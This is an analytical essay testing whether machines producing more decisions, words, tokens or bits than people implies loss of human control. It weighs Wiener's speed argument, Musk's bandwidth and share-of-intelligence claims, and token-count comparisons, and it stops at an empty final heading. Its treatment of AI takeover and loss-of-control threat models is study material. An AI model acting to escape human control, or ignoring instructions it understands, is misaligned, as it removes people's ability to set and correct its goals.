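# Comparing human and machine decision throughput as an argument for loss of control

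## The argument from throughput and its three versions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already write text, screen payments and steer vehicles, and their output is growing. The argument from throughput is that if this growth continues, machines will make more decisions, produce more words or process more information than all people together, and people will then lose control of their own future. The argument appears mostly in interviews, talks and social media posts, often as two large numbers side by side, one for machines and one for people. People who make it tend not to explain how the numbers lead to the loss of control.

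People worried about losing control of machines before recent speakers began comparing the rates at which humans and machines make decisions. Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist, predicted that machines might come to rule mankind. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, defended that prediction against the view that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it.

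### Terms

A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A guest who is equally likely to want tea or coffee gives the host one bit by answering. A *token* is the piece of text that a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) reads or writes at one step. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word letter takes roughly 400 tokens.

*Throughput* is the number of decisions, actions, words or bits a system produces per unit of time. The *throughput ratio* is machine throughput divided by human throughput, both in the same unit. *Latency* is the time between an event and the controller's response to it. A system can have both high throughput and high latency. For example, a postal service may deliver millions of letters a day and still take a week to answer a complaint.

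A *delegate* is a person, organisation or machine that makes decisions on behalf of a person or group, called the *principal*. When a family asks an estate agent to sell its house for at least a certain price, the family is the principal and the agent is the delegate.

*Control* means the ability to set goals, revise them and reliably achieve them. *Loss of control* is a state in which, because of AI systems, people can no longer set goals for what matters to them or reliably achieve those goals. Similarly, when nobody in a house knows how to reprogram the heating timer, the family no longer decides how warm the rooms are, even if the temperature is comfortable all winter.

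### The argument in standard form

Written out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines will produce far more of X than all people together.
2. Whoever produces most of X controls what happens.
3. So people will lose control.

X stands for whatever the speaker has counted, such as decisions, words, tokens or bits. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if control is something one side holds at the other's expense and "machines" form a side. A billion chatbots working for a billion rival customers could write most of the world's words without forming a group with a common goal.

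The first premise can be checked by counting, and for some choices of X it is already true beyond dispute. In *Transcript for Elon Musk*, the podcaster Lex Fridman records an August 2024 remark by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, that a computer running trillions of instructions a second could have done a trillion things in the second between a phone user's keystrokes. If eight billion people each did one sum a second without a break, they would do eight billion sums a second. One machine doing a trillion a second does more than a hundred times as many, yet nobody thinks this means it governs anyone. When X is arithmetic, the first premise is true but the conclusion does not follow from it, so the second premise must be false for that X.

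The argument therefore depends mainly on its second premise. Anyone who uses the argument has to find an X for which producing most of it brings control, and give a reason for thinking so. A larger number in the first premise does not help with either.

Musk offered a counterexample in the same interview. Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, and Musk answered that they might serve as a "source of will". In his account, the cortex, the thinking and planning part of the brain, is much smarter than the limbic system, the older part he associated with appetite, but works largely to keep the limbic system happy. Phones and laptops form a third layer that serves the other two. He suggested that in a benign future, AI might serve people as the cortex serves the limbic system. The neuroscience is rough, and the suggestion about AI is a hope unsupported by evidence.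 But the example does show that the part of a system that does most of the computing need not be the part that sets its goals.

People who accept the second premise usually have one of three things in mind, and they slide from one to another:

- In the **share version**, the majority of decisions decides the future, so whoever makes most of the decisions is in charge.
- In the **bandwidth version**, human instructions carry too few bits to direct machines that do so much more than people can spell out.
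- In the **speed version**, events outrun human reaction, and the matter is settled before anyone can respond.

Each version of the argument can hold when the other two fail. Trillions of machines that each spent a week on every decision could make the overwhelming majority of decisions and still leave people plenty of time to step in. A single runaway car is a problem because of its speed, even though it makes up no majority. A single loyal butler working at an ordinary pace will still get dinner wrong if his employer communicates with him only by one nod a day.

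### Speed: Wiener in 1960

Wiener's paper is an early and careful statement of the speed version. He argued that people could lose effective control even of machines that "do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". Machines act faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so people may not properly understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, when their criticism comes too late to matter.

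Wiener's everyday case was a driver who sees a wall and brakes, but hits it before the braking takes effect. The brakes work and the driver knows what to do, so the delay alone causes the crash. Wiener also compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he can't stand up because he no longer senses the position of his limbs. Similarly, being able to stop a machine is of little use to someone who learns too late that it needs stopping.

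Another of his examples shows that the machine need not be fast. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock because he learns six months late that he should have halted production. By the time he finds out, the damage is permanent. Speed matters here because the controller's latency is longer than the time left before the harm can't be undone. The ratio of the factory's output to that of people blowing bottles by hand is irrelevant.

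Wiener's conclusion was also narrower than the standard form's. He wrote that if people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. A fast machine with the right purpose would still give them the result they asked for, though they would have given up one part of control, the chance to change their minds along the way. Whether that is a disaster depends on how good the original instruction was.

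### Bandwidth: Musk in 2017 and 2024

Musk did much to popularize the bandwidth version. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, Dezeen reported, he said that computers could communicate at "a trillion bits per second" while people, by speaking or typing, managed about 10 bits per second. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines* ties the lower figure to typing on a mobile device, so it is a poor measure of how fast people think. Musk proposed a high-bandwidth link to the brain, which he said "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem".

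In August 2024 Musk gave Fridman a lower human figure, saying that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. This treats a token as one bit, but a token usually carries more because it is chosen from a very large vocabulary. The average also includes the hours of sleep. The 2017 and 2024 figures don't really conflict, since the first describes a person busy typing and the second is a daily average.

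Musk made this an argument about control by adding that slow human output would weaken the link between people and computers, and so make it harder to align AI with "collective human will". He compared the machine to someone who would like to make a plant happy but hears little from it. The comparison assumes a machine that would act on human wishes if it had enough information about them. A wider channel would not fix disobedience, where a machine understands its instructions and ignores them.

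Whether the channel is too narrow depends on how much the delegate already knows. A taxi passenger gives a short address, and the driver makes hundreds of small steering movements that the passenger never specified. Musk came close to conceding this point when he told Fridman that one well-chosen word can convey as much as ten if the listener already has the right ideas in place. He also said that having to compress a thought may force people to work out what matters most in it.

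His own remedy is also hard to reconcile with any argument from the ratio. He thought that implants might raise human output by three orders of magnitude, perhaps six, perhaps more. Six orders of magnitude would take a person from one bit per second to a million. When he said that dealing with humans would be "like talking to a tree", he had in mind a machine running at about a trillion bits per second. Compared with that machine, the person would still be a million times slower. If control depended on the ratio, the implant would fail. It makes sense as a remedy only if there is some absolute rate at which people can say what they want well enough, beyond which the machine's greater speed no longer matters.

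### Share: Altman's counts and Musk's claim of 2026

The best-known numbers for the share version come from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Griffin (2024), in *ChatGPT creators OpenAI are generating 100 billion words per day, CEO says*, reports Altman's February 2024 post that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day and all people on earth about 100 trillion. OpenAI's output was therefore about a thousandth of humanity's. When a follower joked that the figures meant "we need more people", Altman replied that "we need more GPUs", the chips on which AI models run, but he did not mention control.

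*Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Altman as saying in December 2025 that an AI company might now be generating something like 10 trillion tokens a day. He also said that the models at a single company would eventually put out more tokens a day than all of humanity, then ten times as many, then a hundred times. Ten trillion tokens is about 7.5 trillion words, some 75 times his figure for OpenAI from less than two years earlier, though the later number was a loose estimate for an unnamed company. In the passages Thompson quotes, Altman again drew no conclusion about control. *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025) lists the interview's subjects as strategy, product plans, the cost of infrastructure and a stock market listing. In mid-2026 Altman disclosed that OpenAI's heaviest user went through about 100 billion tokens a month. According to *Sam Altman dishes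 on OpenAI's top token user* (Axios, 2026), the worry he acknowledged was the expense.

Altman gives figures that bear on the first premise but does not assert the second, so a writer who cites them as a warning about control is adding the second premise.

Musk does conclude that humans would lose control, but he bases this on their share of total intelligence. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to the transcript, Patel's *Elon Musk*, that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years and that the human share would at some point fall below 1%. Patel asked whether humans would still control the AIs. Musk said it was difficult to imagine that humans with 1% of the combined intelligence would be in charge. He said people could give AI the right values, and argued that an AI built to understand the universe would also care about carrying humanity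 into the future. Patel doubted that this followed, since humans try to understand the universe without expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have at least made protected zones for them. He later said that with a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, it would be foolish to assume that there was any way to keep control.

Musk used the chimpanzee comparison himself that July, in an interview with *The Economist*. Asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years, he said it was unlikely, and that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of something so much more intelligent (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He still thought the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. In 2017 and 2024 he had proposed a faster channel for human wishes as the remedy, but in the conversation with Patel he put his hopes in the AI's values, as one would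 expect from someone who no longer believes people will be in control.

These are claims about a share of intelligence, and they belong with what the research group AI Impacts treats as an argument from inferiority. They are not claims about throughput. People don't hold power over chimpanzees because they make more decisions a day. They plan further ahead, build better tools and cooperate in much larger groups. Ants, which vastly outnumber people, presumably make many more choices about where to walk, and that has got them nowhere near being in charge. Wiener had a human example of the same kind, the clever Greek slave who "must have dominated" his duller Roman master, and there too the delegate's advantage is wit, with nothing said about how many decisions he made. (Wiener offered this as something that must often have happened, and named no actual case.)

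Linking Musk's claim to the argument from throughput would first require showing that intelligence adds up across separate systems, so that "1% of the total" means something definite. The closest he came to giving a unit was the petawatt, a measure of electrical power. The link would also require a reason to think that output per second tracks intelligence, which it doesn't when a thousand copies of one model write the same paragraph, or when the extra words are padding. Musk himself told Fridman that people would probably become far more verbose if human data rates went up. The second premise would still need support, because a large share of intelligence, like a large share of words, gives machines control only if they use it for their own ends and their principals cannot stop them.

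## What counts as a decision, an action or a bit

The claim that machines will soon make most of the world's decisions requires a way to count decisions, and researchers have not agreed on one. Actions are hard to count for the same reason. The bit has an exact definition, but people apply it to such different things that the choice of what to measure can determine the result of the comparison. A computer that handles a trillion bits a second is a hundred billion times faster than a person typing, but it may handle no more bits a second than that person's neurons pass to one another.

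### Three meanings of "decision"

In the loosest sense, a decision is a *selection among options*, where something in a system's input determines which of several possible states it enters. In a stricter sense, the selection must also be *sensitive to reasons*, so that the system would have chosen differently if the case for its choice had been weaker. In a third sense, a selection is a decision only if it is a *commitment* that changes what happens next by closing off other options or making them hard to recover.

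The table applies these meanings to five cases. A branch instruction tells a processor to test a value and, depending on the result, either continue or jump to another part of the program. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software. Each of its tool calls is a request, such as to open a file or run a command.

| Case | Selection among options | Sensitive to reasons | Commitment |
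|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat turning on the boiler | Yes | Only to temperature | Rarely, since it can turn the boiler off again |
| Processor's branch instruction | Yes | No | Almost never by itself |
| Spam filter hiding a message | Yes | To features of the message | Only if nobody finds the message in time |
| Coding agent's tool call | Yes | Often, within its task | Opening a file, no; deleting the only copy, yes |
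| Person choosing a job | Yes | Usually | Yes, often for years |

In the first sense, each of the five cases counts once, so a branch that skips one line of code counts as much as choosing a career, and the processor has by far the highest total. This is how Musk's computer, which executes a trillion instructions between two keystrokes, comes out ahead.

Sensitivity to reasons comes in degrees. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps heating a house whose front door is open, because it responds only to temperature. A spam filter responds to much more, but it usually has no information about whether the recipient has spent a week waiting for a stranger's email. A coding agent may change its next command when a test fails, or when the user has told it to leave a folder alone, which brings it much closer to the person weighing up a job. Anyone counting decisions in this sense has to choose a cut-off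 on that scale, and a small shift in the cut-off could add every spam filter in the world to the count or remove them all.

Whether a selection is a commitment depends largely on facts outside the system that makes it. Suppose a spam filter hides a thousand advertisements and one job offer, and the offer expires before the applicant finds it. The filter did the same thing 1,001 times, and its log entries all look alike, but hiding the offer changed the applicant's life and took away her chance to decide whether to accept the job.

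### Counting human decisions

Psychologists who study human choice have no agreed unit either, although popular figures for human decisions circulate. *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions* (Claassen, Mata and Hertwig, 2025) argues that existing theories of decision-making offer "limited guidance" on how to define and measure food choices.

The best-known figure for how many decisions a person makes is 35,000 a day, or one every 1.6 seconds over sixteen waking hours. It appears in PBS NC's *How many decisions do we make in one day* and in a feature by the German broadcaster DW, which credits it to Barbara Sahakian, a neuropsychologist at Cambridge. DW adds that the true number might be 20,000, or much higher.

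The blog Joyful Public Speaking (2022) traced the citations for the figure of 35,000 decisions a day. A 2018 article in *Psychology Today* links to a 2015 article on leadership by Joel Hoomans, who credits "various internet sources" and a 2013 book by Sahakian and Jamie Nicole LaBuzetta. None of these citations leads to a study that counted decisions. Hoomans conceded that the number might sound absurd, but defended it with a Cornell University estimate that people make 226.7 decisions a day about food alone. Even if correct, that estimate would account for less than 1% of the 35,000. The *Discover* magazine blogger Neuroskeptic looked for the origin of a similar figure, 70,000 thoughts a day, and found figures of 15,000 and 60,000 also in circulation.

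In *Do people make 35000 decisions a day*, a 2016 question on the website Skeptics Stack Exchange, one commenter said nobody could answer without a coherent definition of "decision". Another pointed out that every muscle twitch might qualify. He would count correcting a word as a decision, but not the movements involved.

The food estimate at least has a known source. Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal published it in 2007, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* explains how they got it. They first asked 154 participants (139 in an early news summary) how many decisions they made a day about eating and drinking. The average answer was 14.4. They then asked the same people how many decisions about when, what, how much, where and with whom went into a typical meal, multiplied the answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks in a day, and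 added up the results. The average total was 226.7. Wansink and Sobal took the difference of 212.3 to be decisions people make without noticing.

Claassen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the question was asked. People tend to give a higher total when they estimate the parts of something separately, which psychologists call the subadditivity effect. A man who says he spends an hour a day on his phone may well arrive at two hours if he estimates messages, maps, news and games one by one. Journals retracted 18 of Wansink's papers, but not this one, and the criticism of it concerns its method, not misconduct.

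The criticism shows that the same people, describing the same meals, can produce totals that differ by a factor of almost 16. It doesn't show that 14.4 is correct, since that figure was also a guess. The Max Planck researchers suggest defining food decisions by their context and focusing on those that affect a person's goals. For someone trying to lose weight, these would include choosing between salad and pasta at dinner, but probably not choosing a chair.

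### Ten bits a second

The bit looks like a way out of this, because it comes with a formula. If a person might take any of several actions in the next second, and action *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, then the uncertainty about what the person will do, called the entropy, is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Eight equally likely actions give 3 bits. Eight actions of which one is almost certain give close to none.

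The formula still needs a list of actions. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) point out that measuring the scratching of a toe in microns rather than centimetres distinguishes far more actions, and so yields more bits for the same scratch. They avoid this problem by giving the person a task. For a typist copying a manuscript, pressing two different keys counts as two different actions, but whether a keystroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds makes no difference to the text. They then subtract the noise, which gives an information rate of *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*), where *A* stands for the actions and *C* for the task and everything the person has done so far. The second term is the noise, the uncertainty about the actions that remains once an observer knows *C*. It is zero for a copy without typing errors.

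Their best-known result is that a very good typist produces about 10 bits a second. Such a typist manages 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. Treating the 26 letters and the space as equally likely would give each character almost 5 bits, and the same typing would come to nearly 50 bits a second. Meister gave a more intuitive version to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine. In the next second a typist could produce something like 1,000 different strings of letters, and picking one of them takes about 10 bits.

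Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks that have little to do with typing. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who inspected one for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18. Most rates in their survey are between 5 and 20 bits a second, though those for reading and recognising objects are around 30 to 50. A separate experiment, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, found rates between 4.8 and 6.4 bits a second for people pointing with a mouse.

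Video games show that a count of actions can be very misleading. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft reach 1,000 actions a minute during intense battles, well above the typist's 600 keystrokes. But they use only a few important keys, and many of their presses repeat an order they have already given. Zheng and Meister's estimate of 1 bit per press, which they call generous, gives less than 17 bits a second.

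Estimates for speech differ more. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, put it at about 39 bits a second in all 17 languages they studied. They multiplied the information in a syllable, which ranges from 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, by the number of syllables spoken per second, as CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains. In languages whose syllables carry more information, people say fewer syllables per second, so the product hardly changes. Zheng and Meister get only 13 bits a second for English at a comfortable lecturing pace. They think 39 is too high because it includes much of the redundancy of language, the part a listener could have guessed. Estimates for the same activity can therefore differ threefold depending on how predictable researchers take speech to be.

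### The dispute over what to leave out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, and Andrew Pruszynski have published a reply to Zheng and Meister. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister's figure omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including these would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

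Paradromics, a brain-interface company with a commercial interest in the question, has quantified the same objection. It took 14 groups of joints, allowed each group ten positions, and sampled the body ten times a second, which gives about 465 bits a second for posture alone. The calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely, although hips and knees tend to bend together. The figure also rises with finer measurement, with no natural limit, even if the person does nothing different. Allowing a hundred positions per group doubles it to 930, and also sampling a hundred times a second raises it above 9,000.

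Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* why the lower figure excludes such movements. To turn one face of a Rubik's cube, a person has to position their fingers, steady their grip and correct by touch, but these movements all carry out a single choice, to make that turn. They add to the count only when they change which choices are available.

Sauerbrei's point and the 10-bit figure are therefore compatible. He is talking about everything the nervous system does, while Zheng and Meister are talking about how fast people make the choices a task leaves open. The second quantity matters for the bandwidth version of the argument from throughput because it limits how fast a person can tell a machine what to do, and those instructions don't need to include the signals that control the person's own body.

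This also matters for Musk's proposed remedy, a high-capacity link to the brain. Zheng and Meister predict that with an implant he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and might as well use a telephone. Jiang is more cautious, because all the existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies and so can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans that an implant might tap. But an implant may also pick up a word that the person is reading silently or is about to reject. A word counts as something the person has said only when they select and confirm it, and a wider channel does not obviously speed that up. An interface could therefore record far more bits than the person authorised.

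### Why one person has so many bit rates

Information rates within a single person span many orders of magnitude. Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone, a light-sensing cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits a second, because the retina has already compressed the picture. A typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, the same rate as the whole person's behaviour. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) reports Landauer's 1986 estimate that people learn at about 2 bits a second.

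Part of the drop occurs because the brain's early visual stages process the whole scene in parallel, while deliberate thought seems to handle one task at a time. Nobody knows why so much neural machinery produces such slow output. Zheng and Meister say that the ratio of sensory input to behaviour, about 100 million to one, may be "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

The rest of the drop comes from measuring different things. The figures for the eye describe how much a channel could carry, whereas the figure for behaviour counts only the information that matters to a task. The same gap appears in machines such as AlexNet, an image-recognition program that sorted photographs of about 1.2 million bits each into 1,000 categories. Identifying one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so the program's throughput is about 120,000 times higher when measured at its input than at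 its output.

In 2017 Musk compared a trillion bits per second for a computer with 10 for a person. The next table keeps his figure for the computer and changes only the human quantity.

| Human quantity | Bits per second | Computer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 2 | 500 billion times |
| Typing | 10 | 100 billion times |
| Speech, as Coupé and colleagues measured it | 39 | 26 billion times |
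| Posture, as Paradromics calculated it | 465 | 2 billion times |
| Optic nerve of one eye | 100 million | 10,000 times |
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | about 600 times |
| All neurons, at 10 bits each | 1 trillion | none |

The last row is a crude estimate. It multiplies the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons by the rate for a typical neuron in the cortex, and it ignores the overlap between the signals that many neurons carry. But Musk's trillion is also a raw rate of traffic, so the last row is arguably a better match for it than the human figure he uses, even though both of his figures are in bits per second.

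### The re-description test

Making a cup of tea involves 45 brief subtasks, according to research that Zheng and Meister cite, so it could count as one decision or as 45. Similarly, suppose a coding agent repairs a program by running one script of a hundred commands, and its developers then make it issue the same commands one at a time. The log would now record a hundred actions instead of one, and the ratio of machine actions to human actions for this job would rise a hundredfold, even though the repaired program would be identical.

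A count meant to measure control should stay the same however finely the events are divided. Raw counts of decisions and actions change with the division. In the food study, a finer division raised the total from 14.4 to 226.7, although what people ate had not changed.

Splitting a task can change what happens as well as how it is described. If the coding agent stops after each of its hundred commands and waits for the user's approval, the user has a hundred chances to halt it instead of one.

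Bits do better on the test. Picking one of eight equally likely restaurants takes 3 bits. A couple could also get there through three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list, and they would then have made three decisions of 1 bit each, which again comes to 3. The general rule is

*H*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*|*X*)

The information in two steps is the information in the first plus the uncertainty that remains about the second once the first is known. If the coding agent's first choice fixes the other 99 commands, those commands add no information, however many lines they fill in the log.

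The number of bits in a decision depends on the list of possible outcomes. A couple whose dinner order comes to 3 bits will get a higher figure if they also count which table they sit at. Someone has to choose which differences matter, because the formula doesn't specify them. Without a task to separate signal from noise, gibberish even scores higher than English, since random letters carry more bits per character. The measure also leaves out the stakes, so whether to accept a job and whether to have sugar in one's coffee each come to 1 bit if both answers are equally likely.

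The number of commitments would also stay the same however the process is described, because steps that close off no options add nothing to the total. But counting commitments requires working out what would have happened if each selection had gone the other way, and a record of a machine's output rarely contains that information. For example, whether sending the job offer to the junk folder counts as a commitment depends on the employer's deadline and how often the applicant checks that folder.

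## Comparing total human and machine output

People who compare human and machine output usually count words or tokens, because people and language models both produce text and AI companies publish token totals. Every step of the calculation depends on an assumption. Google's output in May 2026 comes to about 60% of humanity's under one set of assumptions and about 1% under another.

### The human total

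Thompson (2026), whose website tracks the growth of AI models, gets the human total by multiplying three numbers:

16,000 words a day × 1.33 tokens a word × 8.3 billion people ≈ 176 trillion tokens a day

The 16,000 figure was originally an estimate of speech alone. In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues had 396 university students wear recorders that switched on for short stretches of the day, then estimated daily totals from the words recorded. A 2024 replication, with 2,197 participants in 22 samples, lowered the average to about 13,000 words, roughly 12,000 for men and 13,300 for women. Thompson then adds 3,000 words for typing and other writing, without citing a study for that number, which brings the total back to 16,000.

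Multiplying by 8.3 billion also assumes that everyone, including newborns, talks as much as the adults in these studies. Nobody has recorded a representative sample of the world's population, so the true average could be well above or below 16,000.

Other reasonable assumptions give similar totals. Counting only speech, at 13,000 words per person per day, gives 144 trillion tokens a day. Altman's figure of 100 trillion words a day for all people on earth equals 133 trillion tokens. The figures in a caption further down Thompson's page, 20,000 words per person and 8 billion people, give 213 trillion. The highest of these totals is only 1.6 times the lowest.

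The ratio of 1.33 tokens per word applies to English. The programs that split text into tokens break many other languages into more pieces, so a sentence in Burmese can take several times as many tokens as its English translation. Machine totals already include this effect, because companies count the tokens their models handle, but the human total leaves it out and is therefore somewhat too low.

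### The machine total

Google reported that in May 2026 its models were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, for consumers and developers, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is about 107 trillion a day.

Google's later figures cover only its application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other companies' software uses its models. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put this traffic at more than 16 billion tokens a minute in April (Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and about 22 billion in July (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion a minute by late October, or about 46 trillion a day. If Google's total has grown at the same rate as its API traffic since May, it reached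 between 155 and 213 trillion tokens a day by the autumn, about as many as the human total. But Google's total also includes Search and the Gemini app, which may have grown at a different rate.

OpenAI has disclosed less. At its developer conference, OpenAI (2025) gave a rate of 6 billion tokens a minute for its API, which excludes ChatGPT and its 800 million weekly users. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) gives a daily average of about 8.6 trillion tokens for the same API, but this equals 6 billion a minute, so it probably isn't an independent measurement. A rate of 15 billion a minute, or about 22 trillion a day, circulated in 2026.

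The largest totals come from China, and they conflict. The country's National Data Administration counted 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 (Global Times, *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion*, 2026) and more than 500 trillion a day by June (WAM, *China accelerates rollout of 'token factories' to drive AI economy*, 2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also put the June figure at about 500 trillion, nearly four times the December 2025 level (IT之家, *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿*, 2026). But CCID, an institute under the industry ministry, put it at just over 175 trillion (IT之家, *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量*, 2026).

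None of these reports explains the gap. The higher figures imply about 125 trillion a day in December, 140 trillion in March and 500 trillion in June. Use would then have grown by about 12% in the first three months and more than tripled in the next three. A surge in AI agents could have caused that, but so could a change in which services the authorities count. CCID's 175 trillion would continue the slower trend. The National Data Administration has since promised better standards for measuring tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *China Plans To Strengthen AI Token Standards In Computing Push*.

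### From 0.6 to 0.01

Dividing Google's 107 trillion tokens by the human total of 176 trillion gives a throughput ratio of about 0.6. But Google's total includes both the input and output of its models, while the human total covers only what people say and write. If a user pastes in a 40-page lease and asks whether she may keep a dog, Google's total includes the whole lease as well as the model's answer, even if that answer is one word.

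One remedy is to count only the tokens that the models write. Where a company reports a single total, Thompson assumes it is three quarters input and one quarter output. Google's output is then about 27 trillion tokens a day, which lowers the ratio to 0.15. Another remedy is to add what people hear and read to the human total. If people take in three words for each one they produce, that total rises to about 700 trillion tokens, and the ratio for Google's 107 trillion is again 0.15.

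The assumption that a quarter of tokens are output is a weak point in the calculation. Thompson calls a 3:1 split of input to output typical of chat, but elsewhere on the same page he gives about 5:95 for chat, which would make nearly all tokens output. He also checks Google's split by taking a rough figure of 10 trillion generated tokens a day, based on OpenAI's commentary, or 300 trillion a month. He subtracts this from the 1.3 quadrillion tokens Google was processing each month at about that time, and gets 77% input and 23% output. But this compares OpenAI's output with Google's total, so it supports the 3:1 split only if the two companies generated about the same number of tokens.

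The ratio falls much further if the unit changes from tokens to bits. If each output token carries one to two bits, because the text before it makes it fairly predictable, Google's 27 trillion tokens carry 27 to 53 trillion bits a day. If everyone produces 10 bits a second, the rate for a fast typist, through sixteen waking hours, each person produces 576,000 bits a day and humanity produces about 4.8 quadrillion. The ratio is then between 0.006 and 0.011.

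Most of that fall comes from a change in what counts as human output. A person's 16,000 words are about 21,000 tokens, or 21,000 to 43,000 bits at one to two bits per token. The other 530,000 or more bits a day represent everything else people do, such as cooking, driving or sorting post. If the comparison counted only text, and human and machine tokens carried the same number of bits, the bits per token would cancel and the ratio would stay at 0.15.

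Both assumptions about bits are also open to challenge. If each character carries one bit, as assumed for the typist, a token of English carries nearly four bits rather than one or two. People reach 10 bits a second when they concentrate on a task, but few concentrate for sixteen hours. The table shows how much each choice changes the comparison.

| Google's side, May 2026 | Human side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
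| All processed tokens | 16,000 words a person | 0.6 |
| 95% of tokens are output | 16,000 words a person | 0.57 |
| 25% are output | 13,000 words, speech only | 0.19 |
| 25% are output | 16,000 words a person | 0.15 |
| 5% are output | 16,000 words a person | 0.03 |
| 25% are output, 1 to 2 bits a token | 1 bit a second while awake | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| 25% are output, 4 bits a token | 10 bits a second while awake | 0.02 |
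| 25% are output, 1 to 2 bits a token | 10 bits a second while awake | 0.006 to 0.011 |

The highest ratio is about a hundred times the lowest, although every row describes the same company in the same month. At the 4.6-fold annual growth that Google's API traffic showed up to the third quarter of 2026, a hundredfold increase takes about three years, so two people who agree on all the published data could disagree by that long about when Google's output passes humanity's.

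### The projected crossing in June 2026

In February 2026, Thompson projected that all AI models together would produce more text each day than all people by June 2026, and that a single company would do so by January 2027. Both dates follow from his estimates for the end of 2025 and a rule that output grows tenfold a year. He estimated that Chinese companies were generating about 29 trillion output tokens a day at the end of 2025, nearly half of the world total, which puts that total at around 60 trillion. After *t* years it would be 60 × 10ᵗ trillion, which reaches the human 176 trillion when

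*t* = log₁₀(176 / 60) ≈ 0.47

That is about five and a half months, or mid-June. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the largest producer on his list, started from 15.75 trillion and by the same rule would pass 176 trillion in mid-January 2027.

By the same formula, halving the starting total or doubling the human total would delay the crossing by about three and a half months. Thompson's starting total could easily be off by a factor of two, because he has to estimate much of it himself. For Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, he divides revenue by an average price per token, a method that he says tends to miss free and subsidised use. For Musk's company xAI, he also multiplies the number of chips by the share he thinks serve users and by the speed of each chip. Where Chinese companies publish nothing, he works from user numbers, search volumes and market shares. He guesses the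 figure for open models that people run on their own servers, and largely leaves out models that run on phones and laptops.

The rule of tenfold annual growth is also a guess. Thompson calls it conservative because ByteDance's token volume had risen 137-fold in a year and Google's about 50-fold. Google's growth has since slowed to less than fivefold a year, with its monthly total rising from 1.3 quadrillion tokens, announced in October 2025, to 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. China's growth was either faster than tenfold or much slower, depending on which June figure is right.

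His estimate that China was generating 29 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 does hold up. If about 125 trillion tokens a day were in use there in December and a quarter were output, China was generating about 31 trillion. Both figures are based on the assumption that a quarter of tokens are output, so the match supports only his estimate of the total.

The next table adds the two largest published totals for June and compares the sum with the human total of 176 trillion. The two published totals should overlap little, because Google does not offer its models in mainland China.

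| Share of tokens that are output | With China at 175 trillion | With China at 500 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.17 |

If every processed token counts, China and Google together passed the human total by June on either Chinese institute's estimate. But Thompson's projection concerns output. If a quarter of tokens were output and China processed 500 trillion a day, the two together produced about 152 trillion output tokens a day, and the rest of the world's AI systems had to produce another 24 trillion to reach the human total. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI could plausibly have managed that between them. If China processed 175 trillion, those companies would have needed to produce about 105 trillion a day, nearly four times Google's output, which is hard to believe.

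So the projection may have come true on time, but the published data, including newer reports, aren't enough to confirm it. On 17 November the latest figure in 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) was still "over 500 trillion" tokens a day.

### What a token count measures

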